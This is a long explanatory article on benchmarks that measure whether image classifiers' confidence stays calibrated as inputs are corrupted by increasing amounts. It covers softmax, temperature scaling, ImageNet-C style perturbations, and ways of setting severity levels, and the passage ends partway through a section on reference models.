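# Testing whether neural network confidence stays calibrated as inputs drift: graded distribution-shift benchmarks

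## Confidence, calibration and gradual drift

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, and they give each answer a probability of being right. Graded distribution-shift benchmarks test whether these probabilities stay reliable as inputs move away from the training data. Researchers alter ordinary test inputs by increasing amounts and, at each level, compare the network's probabilities with how often it is right.

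The probabilities matter because people build safeguards on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic system should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Neither safeguard works if the network assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

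### From raw scores to confidence

For every input, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Suppose a network has three classes, dog, fox and cat, and gives a photograph the logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.84, where confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts.

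Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three scores would change nothing, while widening the gap between dog and fox would raise the confidence. Softmax also has no option for "none of these", so a photograph of a teapot still has all its probability divided among dog, fox and cat. The lowest possible confidence is 1/K for K classes, which occurs when the probability is split evenly.

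This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that predictions made with 0.84 confidence are right 84% of the time. Checking this requires counting how many of them are correct.

### What calibration means

Weather forecasters faced the same problem long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that an 80% chance of rain means rain should fall on about 80% of days with that forecast over the long run. A single dry day therefore doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

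A classifier is calibrated in the same sense when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. As a formula:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A classifier whose confidence is above its accuracy is overconfident, and one whose confidence is below its accuracy is underconfident.

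Since the definition concerns groups of predictions, checking it means sorting predictions by confidence and counting successes in each group. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that does this for 123 rain forecasts. Of the 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, rain followed 8, or 53%, so these forecasts were a little low. (Fifteen cases are of course very few, and a single extra dry day would have brought the figure down to 47%.)

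Calibration is separate from accuracy. If half of all email is spam, a filter that answers "50% spam" to every message is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point in general form. In practice, models are often accurate but poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate but heavily overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the older network. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

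Silva Filho and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a classifier "well-calibrated" only if its whole list of probabilities is right. Among flowers given probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20% for three species of iris, 70% should be the first species, 10% the second and 20% the third. Silva Filho and colleagues complain that later authors often overlook how much weaker the definition becomes when it covers only the predicted class. Graded benchmarks mostly use the weaker definition because that is the kind of calibration ECE measures.

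Calibration also makes it possible to choose a sensible cut-off. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the best rule is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. This assumes that cases marked 0.8 are positive 80% of the time. If the inputs change and only 60% of those cases are positive, keeping the same cut-off will raise too many alarms.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

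Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found researchers using a confusing variety of names for it and proposed a standard set of definitions. Writing x for the input and y for its correct label, they separate three main cases:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same.
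- In prior probability shift, the classes become more or less frequent while the members of each class look as they did before: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same.
- In concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes, so that the same input now calls for a different answer.

All three kinds of shift occur in medicine. A hospital that buys a new scanner gets images that look different, which is covariate shift. A disease that becomes more common produces prior probability shift. Concept shift occurs if doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, so that a scan that counted as healthy last year may count as diseased this year. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* why it is useful to distinguish them. A correction designed for changed disease frequency can make calibration drastically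 worse if the real cause is a new scanner.

Graded benchmarks imitate covariate shift, and Ovadia and colleagues classify the standard image corruptions this way. The experimenter blurs a photograph of a dog, keeps the label "dog", and assumes it is still correct. That assumption is safe for mild changes, but it can fail. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9.

Drift is distribution shift that grows gradually, as when a camera lens becomes cloudy over months of use. Graded benchmarks represent the stages of drift with shifts of increasing strength.

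### Why calibration on clean data may not last

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on clean data (unperturbed test data from the same distribution as the training data) can become miscalibrated under covariate shift, even though the correct answers stay the same. This is because calibration is an average over the many different inputs that receive the same confidence, and the shift can change the mix of those inputs.

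A model can become overconfident simply because the mixture of its inputs changes. Suppose that, among predictions made with confidence 0.9, four fifths are for sharp photographs, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and one fifth are for dim ones, on which it is right 70% of the time. Its accuracy on the group is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which matches its confidence exactly. If half of the photographs in the group are dim in winter, accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though the model is as accurate on each kind of photograph as before.

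Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state this as an exact condition. Under covariate shift, a given level of confidence keeps its old meaning if and only if the inputs that receive it have the same average true probability after the shift as before. The inputs can still change a great deal. In one of their examples, most of the data moves from one side of zero to the other, but the calibration error stays the same because both the classifier's output and the true probability are symmetrical around zero. Covariate shift therefore need not damage calibration, but this example depends on symmetry, and there is no reason to expect blur or noise to preserve calibration in the same way.

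If confidence matches accuracy in every group of predictions, average confidence must equal overall accuracy. So if drift lowers a calibrated model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, its average confidence must also fall by 30 points for it to stay calibrated. If confidence fell by only ten points, the model would be overconfident by 20 points on average. Equal averages don't guarantee calibration, though, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another.

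Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, since it rewards good probabilities only on the training data. Ovadia and colleagues found that even with handwritten digits, adjusting a model's confidence on clean data gave good calibration on the clean test set but did not guarantee it once they rotated or moved the digits. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports results for models that handle several kinds of input, tested at rising levels of corruption. For Google's Gemini 2.5, since superseded, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5% while average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%, so the excess of confidence over accuracy grew from about three points to 28.

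### The aim: reliable confidence over a model's whole life

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that for a long time researchers mostly tested calibration methods on clean data alone. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) argue that practitioners need reliable confidence during the "entire life-cycle of the model", from inputs like those in training, through every stage of gradual drift, to wholly unfamiliar inputs.

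If a well-calibrated model is right 95% of the time on clean data, its average confidence there should be near 95%. As drift lowers accuracy, confidence should fall with it. Once the input contains nothing the model can use, accuracy drops to chance and confidence should too, which means about 10% for a problem with ten equally common classes. A system that only flags unfamiliar inputs does a different and easier job, because it doesn't estimate how far to trust predictions at intermediate levels of drift.

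Calibration can be measured on "wholly unfamiliar" inputs only if the correct label is among the model's classes. A picture of a dog that heavy noise has all but destroyed is still labelled "dog", so the experimenter can count correct predictions. If the picture shows something outside the model's classes, no answer the model can give is correct, and Ovadia and colleagues check only whether its uncertainty is high.

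With enough labelled examples from the new conditions, an operator could measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy and correct it, but labels tend to arrive late and cost money. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) treat drift as the normal state of deployed systems and design their monitoring around this shortage of labels. Until labels arrive, the operator depends on the model's stated confidence. A graded benchmark reproduces this situation by testing the model on altered inputs without letting it adjust to their labels.

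### Post-hoc calibration and temperature scaling

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained model's confidence with a function fitted on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training. It is cheap, because the network itself stays as it is. The best-known version is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

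adjusted probabilities = softmax(z/T)

With T = 1 nothing changes. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. For the photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in "dog" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature of 0.5 would instead raise it to 0.98. Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the prediction is still "dog" and accuracy stays the same.

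To find T, the practitioner runs the model on clean held-out data and picks the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average over the examples of −log of the probability given to the correct class. The search has one variable and takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of the overconfident 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), temperature scaling is still the most popular calibration method and is now part of scikit-learn, a widely used software library.

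Mattei and Loureiro also show that, at the best temperature, the average penalty expected if the model's probabilities were true equals the average penalty it actually incurs on the held-out data. The fit produces this match for one set of data, and Guo and colleagues state that they assume training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. When drift increases the actual error, the temperature stays at the value fitted on clean data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the benefit of post-hoc methods shrinks sharply as corruption becomes severe.

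### The benchmark procedure in four steps

Graded benchmarks differ in their details but follow a common sequence.

1. Choose the perturbations. Tomani and colleagues used 28 types that their models had not met in training. Nine were geometric changes such as rotation, shear and zoom, and 19 were image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog.

2. Set the severity levels. Each type gets an ordered scale of strengths. Tomani and colleagues used ten, beginning with no perturbation at all; their rotation scale runs from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of ten. For the geometric changes they increased the strength until accuracy reached the level of guessing or the setting would go no further.

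3. Measure calibration at each level. The experimenter runs the same fixed model on every altered copy of the test set, records its confidence and whether it was right, and computes a measure such as ECE. The labels carry over from the original images, so nobody has to label anything again.

4. Combine the results. For each perturbation type, Tomani and colleagues put the predictions from all ten levels together and computed one ECE for the lot. Ovadia and colleagues, with 16 types at five levels each, kept the levels apart and showed how widely the results varied across types at each one. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, also reports its results level by level.

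## The kinds of perturbation used to imitate drift

Tomani and colleagues point out that an input of D numbers can drift in any of 2ᴰ directions, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A benchmark samples at most a few dozen of the possible changes, so its results depend heavily on which ones its builders pick.

Benchmark designers mostly choose perturbations by judgement. Mu and Gilmer (2019) give unusually explicit reasons for their choices in *MNIST-C*, a benchmark of altered handwritten digits. They started with 31 perturbation types from earlier work and kept 15. Each had to lower the accuracy of models of the time, leave the digit readable and resemble something that could plausibly happen to a real image. For variety, they also trained networks on many combinations of the 31 types and avoided groups of perturbations on which the networks performed similarly.

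### ImageNet-C, the common template

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the dataset that most later image benchmarks use as a template. ImageNet-C applies 15 main types of perturbation, grouped into four families, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each family also has one extra type that researchers may use while developing a method.

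| Family | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of these perturbations have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, impulse noise (stray dots) can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich also vary the perturbations within a severity level where they can, for example by giving every picture its own fog cloud.

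Each main type of perturbation comes at five severity levels, which makes 75 altered copies of the whole validation set. Because every copy shows the same scenes, a change in calibration from one level to the next can't come from a harder batch of photographs. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each image receives only one type at one level. This saves storage and computing time, but it compares levels on different photographs.

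Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure accuracy. They define the quantity of interest as a model's average accuracy over perturbations, as opposed to its accuracy under the worst perturbation an attacker could devise:

corruption robustness = E over c [ P(f(c(x)) = y) ]

Here f is the classifier, c is a perturbation, and x and y are an image and its label. In principle the average weights each perturbation by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies, and the benchmark's summary score weights all 15 types equally. Calibration researchers, including Ovadia et al. and Tomani et al., adopted these perturbations and added measurements of confidence.

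### Gaussian noise and defocus blur, step by step

The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, which shows exactly what each perturbation does to the pixels.

To add Gaussian noise, the code first divides all pixel values by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. For every pixel and colour channel it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it. It then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1 and scales the values back up:

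x′ = clip(x + ε, 0, 1), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

For full-size images, σ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at the five levels. At level 1, a mid-grey value typically moves by about 20 steps on the 255-step scale, which looks like film grain. At level 5, it typically moves by about 97 steps, and roughly one mid-grey value in five ends up at zero or full brightness.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a small disk centred on it. The code gives every grid point inside the disk the same weight, scales the weights to add up to one, and then slightly softens the disk's edge. A single bright point therefore spreads into a bright disk, much as a distant street lamp does in an out-of-focus photograph. The disk's radius is 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels at levels 1 to 5. It covers 29 pixels at level 1 and 317 at level 5, where it is almost a tenth as wide as a 224-pixel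 image.

Noise and blur both mainly damage texture and leave the large shapes in place. Noise adds fine detail that was not in the scene, while blur removes real detail. Defocus blur gives the same result each time, but noise is random and varies between runs.

### Moving the picture: affine changes

A knocked camera mount moves the picture, which neither of those operators does. Affine transformations imitate this kind of drift. They rotate, slant, stretch or shift the picture while keeping straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Each point p moves to Ap + b, where the matrix A rotates, slants and stretches the picture and the vector b shifts it.

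Tomani and colleagues used nine geometric changes, all affine: rotation to the left and to the right, shear, and three versions each of shift and zoom (horizontal, vertical and both at once). They shifted CIFAR-10 images, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels, by up to 18 pixels, so the largest diagonal shift leaves less than a fifth of the original picture in the frame.

Geometric changes can greatly reduce accuracy without lowering image quality. In Mu and Gilmer's tests, a simple network correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits, 91.7% of digits in fog, and only 56.3% of digits that had been moved. The tests used only one strength of each change, so these figures don't show that moving digits is worse than adding fog in general.

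Tomani and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 with affine changes and ImageNet with the ImageNet-C corruption types, so a difference between the two sets of results could come from the perturbations, the datasets or the models.

### Adding depth to the scene

The standard operators ignore depth. They apply the same motion blur to a nearby cyclist and to the hills behind, which *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) points out is unlikely with a real camera. When a camera moves sideways, distant objects shift less across the image than near ones, so they should blur less. Blur from poor focus also varies with distance.

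*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* presents 20 types that take the geometry of the scene into account. They fall into eight groups: depth of field, camera motion, lighting, video, weather, view changes, semantics and noise. Fog shows what the extra information buys. ImageNet-C overlays a random cloudy texture without regard to distance. The 3D version uses the standard optical model, in which fog both dims the light from an object and adds light of its own:

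observed colour = R·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

R is the object's colour on a clear day, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance and β is the fog's density. If half the light from a tree 50 metres away gets through, only a quarter gets through from 100 metres. Raising β imitates the way real fog thickens, which suits a test of gradual drift.

Most of these types need the distance to every point in the picture, and some need a full 3D model of the scene, neither of which comes with an ordinary photograph.

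### Perturbations built for one field

A general list of perturbations also omits many of the problems that arise in a particular application. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, using three perturbations with unrelated physical causes, each at five levels.

- Cloud and shadow hide the ground. The software generates soft-edged cloud patterns with matching shadows, covering from about 20% of the image up to all of it.
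- Motion blur imitates the satellite's own movement. Each pixel becomes the average of a horizontal strip 3, 5, 9, 15 or 21 pixels long.
- Sensor noise combines the randomness of light with the noise of the electronics: x̃ = Poisson(ηx)/η + σε.

In the last formula, ηx is the expected number of light particles reaching the detector, σ is the strength of the electronic noise and ε is a standard normal random number. Light particles arrive at random, so a count expected to be n varies by about √n. The variation is 10% with 100 particles but 50% with 4, which is why dim images look grainy. Higher levels reduce η and increase σ.

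Lehmann and colleagues argue that a calibration effect found under all three kinds of damage can't be an artefact of one. Their results also show how much a model's ranking can depend on the kind of damage. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated of the 16 models under cloud from level 2 upwards, but ranked only in the middle under motion blur.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) contains 114 test scenarios for speech recognition. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes graded scales for two common problems, background noise and echo. The noise scale is the signal-to-noise ratio, with steps at 20, 10, 5 and 0 decibels. At 20 decibels the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 10 it has ten times, and at 0 the two are equal. To add echo, the software combines the recording with the measured acoustic response of a real room.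 The echo scale is the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, from 0.2–0.4 seconds in the least echoing rooms to 0.85–1.3 seconds in the most echoing ones.

These scales have a clear physical meaning, unlike a severity level such as "level 3 frost". Both speech projects examine what the models transcribe, so a researcher using their scales for a calibration benchmark would also have to record the models' confidence, for example in each word.

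### Sorting perturbations by cause and effect

Because there are so many lists of perturbations, the same word can mean quite different things. Becker and colleagues propose describing every image perturbation by where in the imaging process it arises and what it looks like in the finished picture. The four origins they distinguish are the environment, the camera's optics and sensor, the processing that turns sensor readings into an image file, and the system that transfers the data. They also list 11 visible effects, such as noise, blur and occlusion.

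Many combinations never occur or hardly matter, and Becker and colleagues settle on 12 groups. The table shows where the 19 ImageNet-C types belong.

| Group | Usual origin | ImageNet-C types |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | optics and sensor | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle |
| Blur | optics and sensor | defocus, glass, motion, zoom, Gaussian |
| Resolution | processing | pixelation |
| Compression | processing | JPEG |
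| Colour | processing | saturation |
| Brightness and exposure | processing | brightness |
| Geometry | processing | elastic transform |
| Weather | environment | fog, snow, frost, spatter |
| Occlusion | environment | none |
| Sharpness and contrast | processing | contrast |
| Transfer faults | data transfer | none |
| Changes over time | varies | none |

Half of the perturbation types fall into two groups, and three groups are empty. Single photographs can't show changes over time, such as flicker, so that gap is unavoidable, but they can show the effects of a dirty lens or a faulty cable. Becker and colleagues tested object detectors on simulated camera and system failures and found abrupt breakdowns that the usual synthetic perturbations represent poorly.

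Blur is their main example of why origin matters. Defocus depends on the aperture, the focus setting and the distance to the object. Motion blur depends on how far things move while the shutter is open, so it has a direction and gets worse with longer exposures. Smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the image and depends more on the software's settings than on the scene. All three look like blur, but a detector that works on one may fail on another. They also worsen in different ways, and drift in a real camera would follow one of these patterns rather than a general "blur" scale.

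The 12 groups capture only part of this argument. Defocus and motion blur share a group despite their differences because both arise in the optics and sensor. Becker and colleagues admit that some assignments are conventions, since many real defects have mixed causes. The scheme is most useful as a checklist for finding what a benchmark has left out. An experiment is needed to show whether two types of perturbation test the same weakness in a model.

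### Counting the same weakness twice

If training a network on one kind of noise also protects it against another, a benchmark that includes both is partly asking the same question twice. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, devised a way to measure this. They train three copies of a network: S on clean images only, A with perturbation a added to half of its training images, and B with perturbation b added in the same way. For each copy they compute the robustness R, which is accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score of a and b is then

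O = max{0, ½ · [ (R_b(A) − R_b(S)) / (R_b(B) − R_b(S)) + (R_a(B) − R_a(S)) / (R_a(A) − R_a(S)) ]}

where R_b(A), for instance, is the robustness of copy A to perturbation b. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other perturbation with the benefit of training on the right one. Suppose the clean-trained copy keeps 50% of its accuracy under b, the copy trained on b keeps 90%, and the copy trained on a keeps 80%. Training on a has then delivered 30 of the 40 possible points, or 0.75. If the fraction in the other direction is 0.25, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the two perturbations are interchangeable in this respect, and 0 means that training on one doesn't help with the other.

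Laugros and colleagues computed the score for all pairs of the 15 main ImageNet-C types, which required training 30 models over two weeks. Two network designs gave very similar results. The types that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped considerably, while others such as brightness overlapped much less.

This skews the overall score, because eight of the 15 types are noises, blurs or pixelation. Laugros and colleagues checked four models that other researchers had made robust to such corruptions. They measured each model's error as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an older network used as the reference. The four models' errors were 10 to 22 points lower than a standard network's on those eight types, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven. The standard network's error was higher on the eight types (81% against 73%), which left somewhat more room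 to improve, but this difference is too small to explain the gap.

They also found two simple perturbations that don't overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One paints over the edges of the image and the other covers a random square. Three of the four "robust" models did worse than the standard network on both. These perturbations hide part of the image, so they belong to the occlusion group, which is empty in Becker and colleagues' scheme.

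Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a type of perturbation to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. This gives a balanced test of different weaknesses, but operators don't always need balance. If most of the drift in a factory comes from lenses slipping out of focus, a heavy weight on blur is appropriate. The overlap score is also based on accuracy rather than calibration. A model's confidence probably goes wrong in similar ways under similar kinds of noise, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with calibration error.

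### When the perturbation destroys the label

A graded benchmark reuses the original labels, so a strong perturbation can make some of them wrong. If a network answers "9" with 95% confidence to an upside-down 6, the benchmark records a confident mistake, even though the answer fits the rotated image. Enough cases like this make a well-calibrated model appear overconfident, and they are most common at the highest perturbation levels, where the benchmark is supposed to be most informative.

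Whether an image's label stays correct after a perturbation depends on the classes and on what the label records. An upside-down dog is still a dog, so large rotations do less harm with photographs of animals than with digits. Becker and colleagues warn that the elastic transform warps the image and moves objects away from the boxes that mark their positions, so an object detector scores lower even if it finds every object. Lehmann and colleagues left artificial clouds out of all their pixel-labelling tests because the task in one of those datasets is to mark the clouds.

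Blur can make an object impossible to recognize even though its label is still true of the scene. For example, a bird 15 pixels wide disappears under a defocus disk 21 pixels across. Such an image is useless for testing accuracy but can still test calibration, because the right response is low confidence. However, if another object stays visible, such as the fence the bird was sitting on, a network that confidently names it is marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

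Checking for this is slow, because somebody has to look at the images. Mu and Gilmer inspected theirs and chose strengths at which the digits stayed readable. Most of their simple network's mistakes were on digits that people read easily, so the errors came from the network rather than the labels. When a benchmark strengthens the perturbation until accuracy falls to chance, we can't be as sure of this at every level.

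### Keeping tuning types out of the test

Nobody knows exactly how a deployed model's inputs will drift, so a test of readiness for drift has to use perturbations that the model's developers haven't prepared it for. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C types, and supply the four extra types for choosing settings.

Mu and Gilmer measured how much accuracy depends on training with the same type of perturbation used in the test. Their simple network averaged 91.2% across the 15 types after training on clean digits. When they trained it further on the type they were about to test, it reached about 99%. When they trained it on the 30 other types and tested it on the one left out, it averaged only 92.6%, so the 99% result does not show that the network can handle unfamiliar perturbations. The effect of training on the other types also varied widely.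 Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87%, while accuracy on digits with an inverted stripe fell from 91% to 75%.

The same rule applies to post-hoc calibration. A temperature fitted on blurred images should look good on blurred images, and this reveals little about fog. Giving the tuning and test types different names isn't enough either, because of the overlaps that Laugros and colleagues found. Tomani and colleagues fit their recalibration methods on images with added Gaussian noise, and their test types for ImageNet include shot noise and impulse noise, which are close relatives. Their affine tests on CIFAR-10 are more demanding in this respect, since a rotated picture has little in common with a noisy one. (For models trained on images from the web the separation is harder still to guarantee, as they have probably met plenty of blur and JPEG compression already.)

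## How perturbation strength is scaled

The designer of a benchmark that includes blur must decide how much blur to apply at each severity level. If the levels are mild, accuracy hardly falls, and a model whose confidence stays the same will look almost as well calibrated as it did on clean data. If the levels are severe, the same model will look badly overconfident.

Designers set the levels in four main ways. They fix the perturbation parameters in advance, search for the parameters that produce chosen accuracies, measure how much of the picture a viewer can still make out, or use standard measures of image quality.

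### Fixed parameters

The simplest method is to write down a list of settings and apply it to every image. Tomani and colleagues did this for their geometric tests, and the *Supplementary Material for Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* gives the schedules in full:

| Perturbation type | Perturbation parameter | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (left or right) | angle in degrees | 0, 10, 20, and so on to 90 |
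| Shear | angle in degrees | 0, 10, 20, and so on to 90 |
| Shift (horizontal, vertical or both) | pixels | 0, 2, 4, and so on to 18 |
| Zoom (horizontal, vertical or both) | scale factor | 1, 0.9, 0.8, and so on to 0.1 |

A fixed schedule uses the same physical settings for every model and laboratory. An operator who knows that a camera mount can slip by 20 degrees can directly look up the result for a 20-degree rotation. The schedule can also be set without running a model first.

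However, equal steps in the setting may not change the image equally. The first zoom step, from 1 to 0.9, changes the scale by 10%, while the last, from 0.2 to 0.1, changes it by a factor of two.

Comparing different types by level number is harder still. Tomani and colleagues also list the accuracy of an ImageNet model at the strongest level of 18 image corruptions. Nine of these entries are enough to show the spread:

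| Perturbation type | Accuracy at the strongest level |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.8% |
| Saturation | 48.0% |
| JPEG compression | 41.1% |
| Fog | 40.9% |
| Frost | 25.0% |
| Defocus blur | 14.8% |
| Shot noise | 7.8% |
| Glass blur | 6.9% |
| Contrast | 6.4% |

Accuracy on clean images was 74.5%. If a model's average confidence also starts at 74.5% and stays the same under every perturbation, the model will be overconfident by 18 points under the strongest brightness change and by 68 points under the strongest contrast change. A reader who saw only these two calibration errors might conclude that the model's confidence adjusts well to brightness changes, even though it doesn't adjust to either perturbation.

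Outside classification, too, the effect of raising the severity level varies by perturbation type. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, has 23 perturbation types at three levels. Blur in the distant part of the scene raised the counting error by 18% at the lightest level and by 182% at the heaviest. For several other types, the increase in error differed much less between levels.

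Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that their types differed in difficulty, and corrected for it in the scores. For each type c they add up a model's error rates E over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₅)

where A is AlexNet's error rate on that type. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, gets 57% for brightness and 89% for glass blur, so it improves on AlexNet far more under brightness changes. The division makes error rates easier to compare, but the images stay as they were, and it has no obvious counterpart for calibration. Dividing a model's calibration error by AlexNet's would reward it on exactly those types where AlexNet happens to be most overconfident.

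The top of a fixed scale is also a choice. ImageNet-C stops its Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.38, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. *ConwayNet* (2026) uses the same five values and then adds 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.20. At 1.20, about two thirds of mid-grey values end up fully black or fully white. Its impulse noise replaces from 3% to 90% of pixel values. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, drops level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. The same model, tested with the same type of noise, would get a different average calibration error from each of these three ranges.

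*DISTRACT* (2026), which perturbs video, is unusually explicit that its fixed levels rank strength only within one type of perturbation, with no claim that equal levels of different types look equally bad. Its noise levels have standard deviations of 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 1.5, so the last step is seven times as large as the one before. If a graph spaced these levels evenly, even a model that got worse smoothly would appear to drop sharply at the end. *DISTRACT* uses the same random noise pattern at every level and only scales it up, which is worth copying because the levels then differ only in strength.

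Perturbations with the same name can use different severity scales. Becker and colleagues applied two programs' versions of "Gaussian blur" to the same photograph and found that the levels did not match. One was the ImageNet-C operator, built as a stress test. The other came from image-quality research, where the levels are meant to look distinct to people. Across the programs they tested, a level 3 perturbation could be barely measurable in one and severe in another.

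### Matching the model's accuracy

The designer can instead choose the accuracy first and then look for the parameter that produces it. Tomani and colleagues use this approach to make the noisy images on which they fit their recalibration methods. (Their test images follow the fixed schedules above.) The search works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on clean held-out images. This is the highest target. The lowest is 1/C for C classes, the accuracy of guessing.
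2. Space N targets evenly between the two.
3. Start with the lowest target. Add Gaussian noise with some trial variance to every pixel of every image, measure the accuracy, and adjust the variance until the accuracy is as close to the target as possible.
4. Store the noisy images with their original labels, and begin the search for the next target from the variance just found.
5. When all N levels are ready, put the images together and fit the recalibration method on them.

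In symbols, target number i is

Aᵢ = 1/C + (i − 1) · (clean accuracy − 1/C) / (N − 1)

For a model with a clean accuracy of 0.91, ten classes and ten levels, the target accuracies run from 0.10, which is chance, to 0.91 in steps of 0.09. If a noise variance of 0.05 gives an accuracy of 0.61 when the target is 0.55, the noise is too weak and the search tries a larger variance. The 0.91 target requires no noise, so the set includes clean images.

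The search uses the Nelder–Mead method, which tests a few values and moves towards the better ones. It doesn't need a derivative, which helps because accuracy is based on a count of correct answers and so changes in small jumps. As printed, the algorithm minimises accuracy minus target. That would push accuracy as low as possible at every level, so Tomani and colleagues must mean the absolute difference.

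This scale works well for testing calibration. A calibrated model's average confidence has to equal its accuracy, so the designer in the example knows before running the test that average confidence should fall by nine points at every step. With fixed levels, the designer doesn't know the expected drop in advance, and accuracy may fall from 0.85 to 0.40 in one step, with no measurement of confidence in between.

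The method becomes less precise near the lowest accuracy target. Once noise has reduced a model to guessing, doubling the noise doesn't change its accuracy, so a wide range of variances meets that target equally well. The search stops at one of them, probably depending on where it started. Confidence may still change over that range, and some networks could become more confident in a wrong answer as the noise grows.

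The lowest accuracy target also assumes that the classes are equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10. In a clinic where 80% of scans are healthy, a model that always predicts "healthy" is right 80% of the time, so a 50% target would require making the tested model less accurate than that useless one.

#### Dependence on the reference model

When difficulty levels are matched using one model's accuracy, they are even only for that model. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) sets the difficulty of its images by the accuracy of a ResNet-50. At the level where the ResNet-50 scores 17%, a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, scores 42%.

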